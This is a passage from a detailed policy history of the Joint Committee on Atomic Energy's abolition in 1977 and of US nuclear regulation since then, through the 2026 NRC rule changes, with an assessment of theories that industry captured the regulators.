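Common Cause, a citizens' lobby that campaigned for more open government, made the best-known attack on the committee. In *Stacking the Deck*, a 38-page study published in December 1976, it called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" and proposed abolishing it. The article *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*, in the trade journal *Electrical World*, summarized the case for abolition. Common Cause pointed out that this was the only joint committee with the power to draft legislation, and argued that it might be unconstitutional.

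The committee was unusual, but that did not make it unlawful, because each house still voted on every bill and could amend or reject it. The stronger objection was that, in practice, Congress usually saw only one proposal.

The committee had promoted nuclear power for more than 20 years, but "huckster" also implies that it did so on behalf of the industry, and some of its last work counts against that. In 1976 the administration requested $249.4 million for the NRC. According to a White House file on the resulting bill, the committee's version authorized $24.9 million more, including $20.9 million for research to support regulation. The committee meant to restore money that the NRC had unsuccessfully sought from the budget office. A committee trying to keep the regulator weak is unlikely to have done this. Still, manufacturers could also benefit if publicly funded research settled doubts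 about their designs, and the appropriations committees had yet to provide the money.

The committee regularly answered complaints about secrecy by pointing to how much it published. Its 1974 report on Symington's bill listed hearings and studies on power plants and the environment, the breeder reactor, accident insurance and other subjects. The list was a fair reply to the charge that the committee told the public nothing, but it did not address the complaint that the same small group chose the witnesses, wrote the bills and controlled the secret material.

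Common Cause was not neutral either. In a talk from about 1976, in a collection kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the speaker listed it among the organizations that opponents of nuclear power had enlisted. The speaker said that supporters had recruited engineering societies and trade unions and were reportedly raising $7 million. Common Cause's position is a reason to check the study's claims against the record, as with the committee's own publications.

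### January to September 1977

The House acted first, on 4 January 1977. When it adopted its rules for the new Congress, the Democratic majority took away the Joint Committee's power over House bills and divided it among the House's own committees. The Atomic Energy Act required both chambers to send their atomic energy bills to the Joint Committee, but the Constitution lets each house set its own procedure. The committee's unusual strength had therefore depended on both chambers choosing to use it, and the House could stop doing so without the agreement of the Senate or the President.

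For the moment, the Joint Committee still existed and kept its power over Senate bills. The Senate ended that power as part of a wider reorganization. Senators Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois and Bill Brock of Tennessee had submitted a plan on 15 October 1976, with 11 co-sponsors. The CIA's *S. Res. 586* (1976), a memorandum by officials tracking the plan, reported that a number of senators wanted it to be the first business of the new Congress. The Senate adopted a revised version on 4 February 1977. It merged several committees, limited how many seats a senator could hold, and gave the Senate's share of jurisdiction over atomic energy to its standing committees.

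The Joint Committee now had no bills to consider in either chamber, but because it had been created by law, only another law could abolish it. The Senate passed a bill to do so on 31 March. The House passed it with amendments on 5 August, and the Senate accepted them the same day. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill on 20 September.

Sources give three dates for the committee's end. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* (2017) uses 4 January, when the committee lost its legislative power in the House. The Congressional Research Service uses 5 August, when Congress finished work on the bill, but the newspaper account it quotes about that event appeared on 5 January and covered the House's rule change. The committee legally ended on 20 September. *42 USC 2258*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, transfers references to the committee in other laws to its successors from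 that day. A recess probably explains much of the delay after 5 August, since under one of the U.S. Congress' *Concurrent Resolutions* (1977) both chambers were away until 7 September.

### Where the jurisdiction went

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) named no successor committees. The changes of January and February had already distributed the Joint Committee's work. The law referred throughout to whichever committees had jurisdiction under the rules of each house, so either house could move the work again without a new law.

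| Part of the jurisdiction | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and other military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Research and development of civilian reactors | Science and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Regulation of the civilian industry | Interior and Insular Affairs; Interstate and Foreign Commerce | Environment and Public Works |
| Exports and non-proliferation | International Relations | Foreign Relations; Governmental Affairs |

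Ten committees now shared the work that the Joint Committee had done. Congress had separated the AEC's promotional and regulatory duties in 1974, and dividing the Joint Committee's work separated the corresponding duties in Congress. Different Senate committees now wrote the breeder reactor's budget and oversaw reactor safety. For example, when President Carter nominated Albert Carnesale to the NRC in 1980, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works held the hearing. Its members included Howard Baker, who had tried in 1972 to take safety research away from the AEC's reactor developers.

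Congress preserved the old committee's most valuable right, which was to be kept "fully and currently informed". The NRC and the head of the new Department of Energy, which was about to absorb ERDA, now owed this duty to the successor committees. The Defense and State departments had a similar duty on national security matters. The committees could still borrow staff from the agencies, but they now had to pay for them and get written consent from the committee that managed their chamber's administration. The law also repealed the chapter containing the requirement for Symington's annual report, which had been in force for less than three years.

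### Why Congress abolished it

Concern about capture was strongest in the House. The *New York Times* interpreted the January vote as a sign that liberals wanted to slow nuclear power and pay more attention to health, the environment and proliferation. But the industry's supporters had won ballot contests in seven states in 1976, including California and Ohio, so the vote did not follow a public revolt against reactors. Fear of the industry's influence does not explain why Congress moved jurisdiction over nuclear weapons to other committees.

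Fear of proliferation had grown since May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Activists in both parties accused the Joint Committee of failing to deal with the spread of nuclear technology. The committee did approve a bill on the subject on 15 September 1976 (Congressional Record, 1976), but it did not become law before the Congress ended. A later bill, listed in the Congressional Record (1978) under 10 March, became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act after the committee had been abolished. Proliferation also gave the foreign affairs committees a reason, separate from reactor safety, to claim jurisdiction over nuclear matters.

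Other committees had wanted a share of atomic energy for years, so ambition alone does not explain their success in 1977. By then Interior had held its own hearings for two years, most of the Joint Committee's old defenders had left, and both chambers were reorganizing their committees. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) treats the abolition as part of a longer trend in which each chamber took back authority it had given to joint committees. The few joint committees that remain have almost no part in legislation. The article also quotes a senior Senate Republican aide who thought even the atomic energy committee "wasn't really that effective".

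Congressional reform and rivalry between committees explain when and how the Joint Committee was abolished better than capture does. Bolling's recommendation and the Stevenson-Brock plan were both part of efforts to reorganize Congress as a whole, and ten committees gained part of the Joint Committee's jurisdiction. The charge of capture contributed by making the Joint Committee hard to defend, particularly among House Democrats. The abolition is weak evidence that the charge was true, because many of the members who voted for it had other reasons.

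## 1975–2026: What a separate regulator and divided committees changed

In January 1975 the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work but not its duty to promote nuclear power. If that duty had made the AEC lenient, the NRC should have been stricter. Comparing the two agencies is an imperfect test of this, because electricity demand, interest rates and public opinion were also changing, and many of the same people stayed in charge for several years.

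### The AEC's people and the AEC's licences

The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, and the AEC's rules and licences stayed in force. William Anders, the NRC's first chairman, had been an AEC commissioner, and Marcus Rowden, another of the first five commissioners, had been the AEC's general counsel. About 50 power reactors were already running, and the staff could hardly question the reactors' designs without questioning their own earlier decisions.

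In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, who had led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, suggested that the agency stop approving a type of containment that used a pool of water to condense escaping steam. The pool allowed manufacturers to build a smaller and weaker shell. Joseph Hendrie, a senior regulatory official who became chairman of the NRC in 1977, saw some merit in the idea but replied that reversing an accepted policy "could well be the end of nuclear power".

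The new agency could still act against its licensees. On 13 March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because an engineering firm had used a faulty method to calculate how much stress an earthquake would put on their pipes. The AEC had refused to close 20 reactors despite doubts about their emergency cooling. This is some evidence that separation had made a difference, but the pipe case was easier to decide because the calculations contained a plain mathematical error, whereas experts disagreed about the cooling systems.

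### Three Mile Island

Two weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut the flow. According to the NRC, about half the core melted, but there was no major release of dangerous radiation. The long hearings of 1972 and 1973 had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while this accident began with a small leak that the operators did not recognize.

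The NRC had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the emergency cooling too soon. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to interest his superiors in problems at Davis-Besse, and met two of the commissioners only six days before the accident.

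President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, the commission noted that one purpose of the 1974 reorganization had been to separate the regulator from promotion, but quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Kemeny Commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. The staff could also label a problem affecting many plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving it.

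The NRC's practice of setting generic problems aside is stronger evidence of an agency-wide attitude than one commissioner's opinion. Like the AEC's two-step licensing, this practice postponed the difficult questions, even though the NRC had no legal duty to promote the industry.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. He was more concerned with management than with loyalty to industry. He thought nobody was really running the NRC, since five commissioners shared responsibility for it and spent little time supervising the staff. Rogovin and Kemeny both wanted a single administrator to replace the commissioners. Carter kept the commission but replaced Hendrie as chairman and gave the chairman more authority over the staff.

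If the staff still wanted to help the industry, changing the statute had not been enough to change that. If the agency simply lacked effective leadership, it might have missed the warning from Davis-Besse even with a staff devoted to safety. Four years was also a short time to judge a new agency, particularly one that had answered to the Joint Committee for more than half of that time.

### What the accident changed

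After 1979 the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning, each plant's operating history, and how small equipment failures could grow into severe accidents. It stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. The electricity companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance, so the NRC was not solely responsible for later improvements.

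Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, published by the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP, 2026). They write that after the accident Congress and the NRC put safety at existing reactors ahead of new licences, and that the stricter standards frustrated the companies. On this account, the accident changed the regulator more than its separation from the AEC did. But the separation may have added to the accident's effect, since an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power might have found it harder to stop licensing for so long.

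The emergency planning rules also gave state and local governments a role in reactor safety again, eight years after Minnesota had lost its attempt to set radiation limits. Each plant now needed a workable plan for protecting the people around it. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that people living around the nearly finished Shoreham plant on Long Island could not evacuate safely. It refused to take part in the planning, and the state supported it. The NRC eventually licensed Shoreham, but the plant never went into commercial operation.

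Complaints that the NRC was too lenient continued. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the campaigning watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accused it of having acquiesced to the industry for nearly twenty years by letting significant safety problems fester. An official inquiry soon reached a similar conclusion about one plant, Davis-Besse. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant's owner to shut the reactor by the end of the year and look for cracks, but it then accepted a date in mid-February. When workers inspected the lid of the reactor vessel, they found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this.

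If the inspector general was right, the staff put the company's finances ahead of caution 27 years after the dual mandate ended, so a promotional duty cannot have been the only reason for leniency. Whatever their legal mandate, regulators deal with the same companies every week and know what a shutdown costs those companies.

### The complaint that the NRC was too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint. An official who approves a reactor that later melts down can expect blame, but hardly anyone will blame him for a reactor that was never built, even if the coal plant that runs in its place kills people through air pollution. The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power had given its officials a reason to consider what would be lost by rejecting a reactor, and the NRC's officials had less reason to do so.

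The physicist Bernard Cohen used construction costs to make this case in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He reported that new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 per cent and the electrical cable by 36 per cent between the early and late 1970s. Rules that changed during construction were especially expensive because builders had to tear out finished work. Cohen concluded that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

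Nuclear plants cost far more than utilities expected. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 plants, excluding interest.

| Construction began | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 169% |

The plants in the first row cost about twice the estimate, even though most of them were running before the NRC existed. This is evidence against the idea that creating a separate regulator caused the overruns. It is weaker evidence about regulation in general, because the AEC was also tightening its rules by the early 1970s, and plants in the middle rows had to meet both the AEC's later rules and the NRC's.

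Utilities had other problems as well. They borrowed heavily to build, and interest rates rose steeply in the late 1970s. A dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project grows to

1.06¹⁰ ≈ $1.79 at 6 per cent, or 1.12¹⁰ ≈ $3.11 at 12 per cent.

A delay cost much more in 1980 than it would have in 1965. Growth in electricity demand also fell, from about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil embargo to less than half that. Some utilities slowed construction because they no longer needed the power so soon. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978.

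Management also affected how long reactors took to build and how much they cost. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers used the wrong unit's drawings when they designed earthquake supports, and the discovery in 1981 led to years of checking and repairs. In Florida, the second St. Lucie reactor took about six years to build and cost about $1.4 billion, while Shoreham, which had a similar output, cost more than $5 billion. Both had to satisfy the NRC, but Shoreham started four years earlier and so faced more rule changes.

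*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as engineering and the supervision of labour, rather than reactor hardware. Regulation could still have caused some of these soft costs, because new rules also create work for engineers and supervisors. It is therefore hard to put a single figure on regulation's share of the increase, but Cohen's estimate is probably too high.

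More recent evidence also supports both sides. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval, which few start-ups could afford. On the other hand, the NRC issued licences for 14 reactors under its previous licensing system, and companies finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and construction costs stopped most of the others after the NRC had licensed them. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a misleading figure from the American Action Forum, a think tank, that the NRC had approved only two nuclear plants since 1989 under that system.

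### Many committees, and a proposal to go back to one

The committees that succeeded the Joint Committee gave both critics and supporters of nuclear power more places to press their case. In 1979 House and Senate committees separately investigated Three Mile Island. In 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further money for the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which had been the top priority of the AEC and the Joint Committee a decade earlier. Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader and a former member of the Joint Committee, could not save it. A united Joint Committee might have, though the reactor's estimated cost had grown several times over and uranium had turned out to be plentiful.

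Dividing oversight among committees sometimes worked against caution. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the NRC, threatened a deep budget cut unless the agency became less burdensome. The agency soon adopted a lighter system of inspection. Domenici had influenced it through his control over its budget, without the help of any committee responsible for nuclear safety. Longstreth and colleagues call this period a "near-death experience" for the NRC.

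In July 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It proposed either a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, or a committee in each chamber with power over both authorizations and appropriations. The commission gave few reasons for choosing the joint committee as a model. The Congressional Research Service supposed that the commission saw similar challenges in atomic energy and intelligence, and listed what Congress might gain or lose by copying the atomic energy committee.

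| Possible benefits | Possible dangers |
|---|---|
| Better protection of secrets | A closed alliance of legislators, agency and interested parties |
| Coordinated oversight of the agencies | "Group think" in a small panel |
| Faster and more certain action | One panel with a say over programmes, money, appointments and the final text of bills |
| Less duplicated work | Fewer alternatives for the rest of Congress to choose from |

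The report also gave reasons to doubt that Congress could recreate the old committee's power. The Supreme Court had since struck down the kind of legislative veto the committee relied on, and different parties had never controlled the two houses while the committee existed. Most members of Congress in the 1950s had known and cared little about atomic energy, but by 2004 nearly all members had strong views on terrorism.

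A better right to information would not have been enough either. Both intelligence committees had been entitled since the 1970s to be kept "fully and currently informed", the same wording the Joint Committee had relied on, yet the September 11 commission thought their oversight had failed. The Joint Committee got more from those words partly because it took part in the AEC's decisions. This had a drawback, which Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained of in 1960 as a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

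Green and Rosenthal thought the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology without the Joint Committee. That supports copying the committee to expand a programme quickly, but gives little reason to copy it to find out what an agency has missed. The Senate reorganized its oversight in October 2004 without adopting the proposal for a similar joint committee, and neither chamber's intelligence bill included it.

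### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

Twenty years later, large majorities in both parties accepted at least part of the complaint that the NRC was too cautious. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the agency to revise its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also reduced fees for developers of new reactors.

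The act did not restore the AEC's duty to encourage nuclear power, and it required the new mission to stay consistent with existing law on public safety. But the NRC now had to consider whether its own rules held the industry back. The mission statement it adopted in January 2025 refers to "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the change told the agency to enforce only a bare minimum of safety. The act's word "unnecessarily" is compatible with either view, since people disagree about which safety margins are necessary.

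President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard to the drawbacks of such caution. He called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and required decisions on new reactors within 18 months. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, nuclear executives attended the signing. One of them, Joe Dominguez of Constellation, the largest operator of American nuclear plants, said regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem. The White House said the orders would not remove any commissioners, but three weeks later Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson.

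Other orders signed that day encouraged the departments of Energy and Defense to approve reactors on federal land under their own legal powers. NBC Los Angeles reported that the NRC would have no direct role in these projects, which were to supply military bases and AI data centres. The Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's development work, could now both help a company develop one of these reactors and decide whether it was safe enough to run, combining promotion and safety approval as the AEC had.

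### What was final by December 2026

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish revising its regulations. By early September the agency had nearly finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but it had little time left to make them final. The rules it proposed that month included a broad rewrite of reactor licensing and oversight, which Law360 described in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

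| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optional licensing system for advanced reactors (Part 53) | Final; the NRC approved it on 25 March 2026 |
| Fewer environmental reviews for routine approvals | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Use of Energy and Defense Department reactor data | The NRC finalized it in October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final; applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
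| Narrower role for the ACRS | Due on 1 February 2027, unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |

Some of these changes began before Trump's order. Congress asked for a new licensing system in 2019, and National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) describes the environmental rule as a separate project that the NRC proposed in July 2024.

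The order did influence Part 53. It directed the NRC to reconsider two ideas familiar from the dispute with Gofman and Tamplin: that radiation risk rises in proportion to dose even at low levels, and that plants should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. An earlier draft of Part 53 would have required plants to have a programme for keeping public doses as low as reasonably possible. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, reports that the final version drops that aim but requires plants to control and monitor their releases. The NRC replied that its general radiation rules already gave enough protection.

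The new hearing rule sets strict deadlines and removes the file that NRC staff used to compile for the parties, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC dropped two of its more restrictive ideas, including limits on which non-lawyers could represent a party. Critics in the 1970s relied on hearings and internal documents to find out what AEC engineers thought, so the loss of the file could matter more than the deadlines.

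The change to the ACRS would undo part of Clinton Anderson's work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, nor could it recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The commissioners could still ask it for a specific review. The ACRS's chairman supported the change, but outside advisers who wait to be asked are less likely to find a problem the agency has overlooked.

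### The charge that promotion has returned

Critics have made this charge most directly against the October rule. It lets a company support its application for a commercial licence with tests and analysis from a reactor that the Energy or Defense Department has already approved. Opponents including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department warned that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Some of the data may be secret, and the departments may accept risks that the NRC would not.

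The NRC answers that the rule delegates none of its decisions and does not allow it to skip an independent review. It added a statement to the final text that safety standards would not change. Applicants must also identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, including differences in site, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. There is a sensible case for the rule, because a reactor that has run provides better evidence than a calculation, and the AEC's critics had complained for years that nobody would do the experiments.

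The defence depends on the NRC having enough staff to check what it receives. According to FedScoop, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff, and the White House budget proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The rule does not require reviewers to accept a file that another department has already approved, but overworked reviewers have a strong reason to do so. If they did, the second review would miss the same problems as the first.

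The House has voted both to loosen nuclear licensing and to require more disclosure. Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, reports that in November the House voted to drop the compulsory hearing on some applications when nobody asks for one. It also passed, by 394 votes to 3, a bill that would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a licence. Another bill it approved would require the Energy Department to publish more about the nuclear facilities it authorizes.

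## Was it capture? The explanations and the evidence for each

People who have studied the AEC and the Joint Committee disagree about what caused the AEC's habits, and whether the critics of 2026 are right to fear a return to those habits depends on the cause. Some think industry captured both bodies. Others think the government wanted reactors for its own reasons and brought industry in. Still others think a small circle kept everyone else out for 20 years. The committee's members thought the partnership had worked well.

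### Industry in charge

Common Cause's *Stacking the Deck* called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the industry, a charge that does not depend on bribery. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) applies the iron triangle model, in which an agency, a congressional committee and private firms do one another favours and therefore all want things to stay as they are. On this view, the utilities got licences, research and a limit on their liability. The AEC got a committee that defended its budget, and the committee's members got a growing programme to take credit for.

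None of them had to act corruptly, and none stood to gain by drawing attention to a hazard. That would explain why the AEC withheld its new casualty estimates in 1965, when manufacturers were beginning to sell reactors in large numbers, and why the committee settled for a letter that left the estimates out.

This account fits the years after 1963 much better than the 1950s, when most utilities were in no hurry to own a reactor and the committee's majority backed the Gore-Holifield bill against the industry's wishes.

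Some critics were more concerned about the power of experts than about companies. Benson quotes a California activist who objected to rule by a "small elite corps of nuclear experts" and wanted democratic control of technology. Such an elite could have governed even a programme with no private companies.

### Government in search of an industry

Green and Rosenthal argue that the government's enthusiasm came first. Their best evidence is that the committee was demanding a bigger programme years before any company could own a reactor.

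Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991), a history of commercial nuclear power from 1945 to 1975, made a related argument. It described a "proministrative state", in which professional experts and government administrators drew power from each other. The AEC had scientists, laboratories and money, but hardly anyone was asking for nuclear electricity, so its experts had to create demand for what they knew how to make. In Balogh's account of the collapse, the growing programme involved specialists from other fields and agencies, who had their own standards and less at stake in reactors. When their disagreements with the AEC's engineers became public, citizens' groups could use them.

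*The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (1982), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the Joint Committee as very aggressive and expansionist and said it worked "symbiotically" with the AEC. The committee used its power largely outside the formal legislative process, and officials made many basic decisions in private before the public heard about them. The article also argued that these special powers and the secrecy provoked the reaction that destroyed them, but only once they had become troublesome to many people.

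A shared promotional mission easily explains why the committee so often wanted more than the companies did, which industry capture leaves unclear. But the mission is harder to detect after 1963, once General Electric and Westinghouse were taking orders. A senator who believed in reactors and a company that sold them then both wanted the AEC to issue the same licence quickly, so we can't tell from the licence whose wishes had influenced the agency.

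### One venue, then many

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), a book proposal, Baumgartner and Jones asked how arrangements like this one can last for decades and then collapse quickly. The book was to cover eight public issues, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, but they planned to analyse only nuclear power in full. It was published in 1993 as *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*.

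*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarises the theory that a policy monopoly needs an institution that limits who takes part and a favourable image of the policy that makes everyone else content to leave it alone. Nuclear power had an excellent image after the war, when people associated it with cheap electricity, cleaner air and new technology. Public attention then fell, leaving the details to the AEC, a few congressional committees and experts who mostly worked for private companies.

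Opponents who take the issue to a new venue may find people there who see it differently and whose criticism can damage the policy's image. Other institutions then have a reason to take up the issue, which brings in more critics. Change can be fast because each step makes the next more likely.

Baumgartner and Jones measured both image and venue over time. For image, they used the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of popular magazines. They classed each article's title as favourable or unfavourable by whether an industry leader would have been pleased or sorry to see it. The number of articles each year measured attention, and the balance of favourable and unfavourable titles measured tone. For venue, they used the published indexes of congressional hearings. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson's *Studying Policy Dynamics* describes these two sources as a way to trace public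 and media attention since the Second World War. The project also drew on the *New York Times*, directories of associations, share prices and regulatory data. It relied on plotting trends rather than on statistical models.

Opposition to nuclear power grew from the late 1960s, and in the 1970s unfavourable articles began to outnumber favourable ones. More congressional committees took up the subject, and attention in Congress became increasingly negative. By the end of 1977, ten committees had formal jurisdiction over what had once belonged to the Joint Committee. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* quotes its term for such a change from a 1991 article by Baumgartner and Jones. A subsystem has collapsed when interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" can intervene in policy in critical ways.

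In their theory, neither changing opinion nor changing venues has to come first, because each reinforces the other. For nuclear power, the dates suggest that critics began with a venue they already had, the AEC's own hearings. Benson cites a 1973 estimate that opponents were intervening in most licensing cases there from about 1968. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin reached a Senate pollution subcommittee in 1969, and NEPA gave opponents strong new grounds for going to court from 1970. All this happened before the press had clearly turned against nuclear power, or as it was turning.

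The industry was still winning ballot contests in 1976, so voters turned against it later, if at all. Criticism from scientists and the press may therefore have influenced Congress more than public hostility did. Chance also played a part, since Congress did not pass NEPA to deal with reactors.

According to Benson's figures, the AEC took an average of 14 months to review applications for the construction permits it granted before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971. The average rose to 40 months for applications under review at the time and was 33 months for later ones. The 40-month figure exaggerates the ruling's effect, because a slow review was more likely than a quick one to still be in progress when the court ruled. Review times had also been rising since the late 1960s.

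Opponents' objections seldom succeeded in these hearings. Benson cites a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. But when opponents questioned a plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents, its construction permit took about 11 months longer than others considered in the same year. Cohen attributed the delays mainly to the regulatory staff's uncertainty about safety. If she was right, opponents had an effect mostly because they raised questions the staff could not easily answer.

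Baumgartner and Jones explain the collapse of the monopoly better than its origin. They propose that economic interests become powerful by "constructing institutional arrangements to support themselves", with help from sympathetic officials. But the Joint Committee got its exclusive jurisdiction in 1946, when there was no nuclear power industry. The companies came later, after Congress had built the institution mainly to oversee weapons.

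Nuclear policymaking was also never fully closed to outsiders. According to Cairney, the political scientist Hugh Heclo warned in 1978 that people who look for closed triangles tend to miss the open networks around them. In the Fermi case alone, those networks included a dissenting commissioner, an appropriations subcommittee, a governor and three unions.

### The case for the partnership

The Joint Committee's defenders could point out that it knew its subject, kept secrets, insisted on its right to information and was effective. Congress wanted an advanced nuclear programme while the country was competing with the Soviet Union, and it got one.

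Those who doubt the capture explanation can also cite the safety record. No accident at a commercial reactor during the AEC's lifetime is known to have killed a member of the public, and the containment held at Fermi. Nor did the AEC approve every site. According to Benson, the utilities behind proposed reactors at Bodega Bay in northern California and Ravenswood in New York City gave up after the AEC's staff indicated that it was unlikely to support a licence. Officials also had to judge machines that nobody had operated before, which are easier to judge in hindsight.

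The weakness of this defence is that a good record over a short period does not establish much. Take 250 reactor-years as a round figure for commercial operation up to the end of 1974. If the chance of a major release is *p* per reactor per year, the chance of having none in that time is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.012, or 1 in 84. A record without a major release is therefore good evidence only against a risk higher than that. The most pessimistic expert guess in WASH-740 was 1 in 100,000, and the AEC's record could not have ruled out a risk a thousand times greater.

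Benson's results on safety also give reason for doubt. He found that reactors with longer reviews for their operating licences later had fewer minor safety incidents of the kind that plants must report. A review that was 1 per cent longer went with about 0.4 per cent fewer incidents a month. The average operating-licence review took 21 months for plants licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 46 months for those under review when it came. If the relationship held over that whole range, the longer review would go with

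(46 ÷ 21)⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.73

times as many incidents, or about 27 per cent fewer. Benson controlled for reactor age and technical features, among other things, but warns that his data cannot establish cause and effect. Minor incidents are also an uncertain guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Still, the finding is some evidence that the AEC's quick reviews had a cost in safety.

The Joint Committee and the AEC were better at expanding nuclear power than at finding out whether the expansion was safe. According to an official history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting commercial nuclear power, and the least to regulation.

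### The capture test, episode by episode

Carpenter and Moss's test depends on first defining what the public interest required. A reasonable standard is that people exposed to nuclear hazards should have had the protection the government's safety experts thought necessary, and should have known when those experts had doubts. Someone who thought the country urgently needed nuclear power might accept a lower standard.

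| Episode | Industry intent | Industry action | Resulting policy | Evidence against capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration programme, 1955–57 | Help with costs, from the few companies interested | Negotiated over terms | Research aid and free use of fuel | The AEC had to recruit companies |
| Fermi permit, 1956 | An early permit | Spent $8 million before the AEC decided | A permit despite the ACRS's doubts | The committee helped opponents and withheld a subsidy |
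| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Protection from ruinous claims | General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant | A $560 million cap on liability | The AEC's staff wanted unlimited cover; the committee chose the cap |
| Siting rules, 1961–62 | Plants near customers | A trade association rewrote the draft | Less reliance on distance, more on engineering | The ACRS also wanted flexibility |
| Uranium mines, 1967–71 | A limit of 36 WLM | Argued that stricter limits were not feasible | A limit of 4 WLM, after delays | The Labor Department imposed a strict limit |
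| Emergency cooling, 1971–73 | Looser criteria, except for General Electric | Argued for them at the national hearing | Slightly stricter criteria | The final rule went against the manufacturers |

The siting rules come closest to meeting the test for capture, but it is doubtful whether the change harmed the public. That depended on safety equipment whose reliability was still disputed ten years later.

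Industry's intent and action are just as clear for the Price-Anderson Act. But the companies did not need the committee's cap on total compensation, the provision that could hurt victims most.

In the Fermi case, the AEC plainly favoured the company over its own experts' advice. But the company's permit application and early spending are weak evidence of improper influence, and the commissioners had their own reasons for wanting the reactor. Much the same applies to the AEC's neglect of safety research in favour of the breeder reactor.

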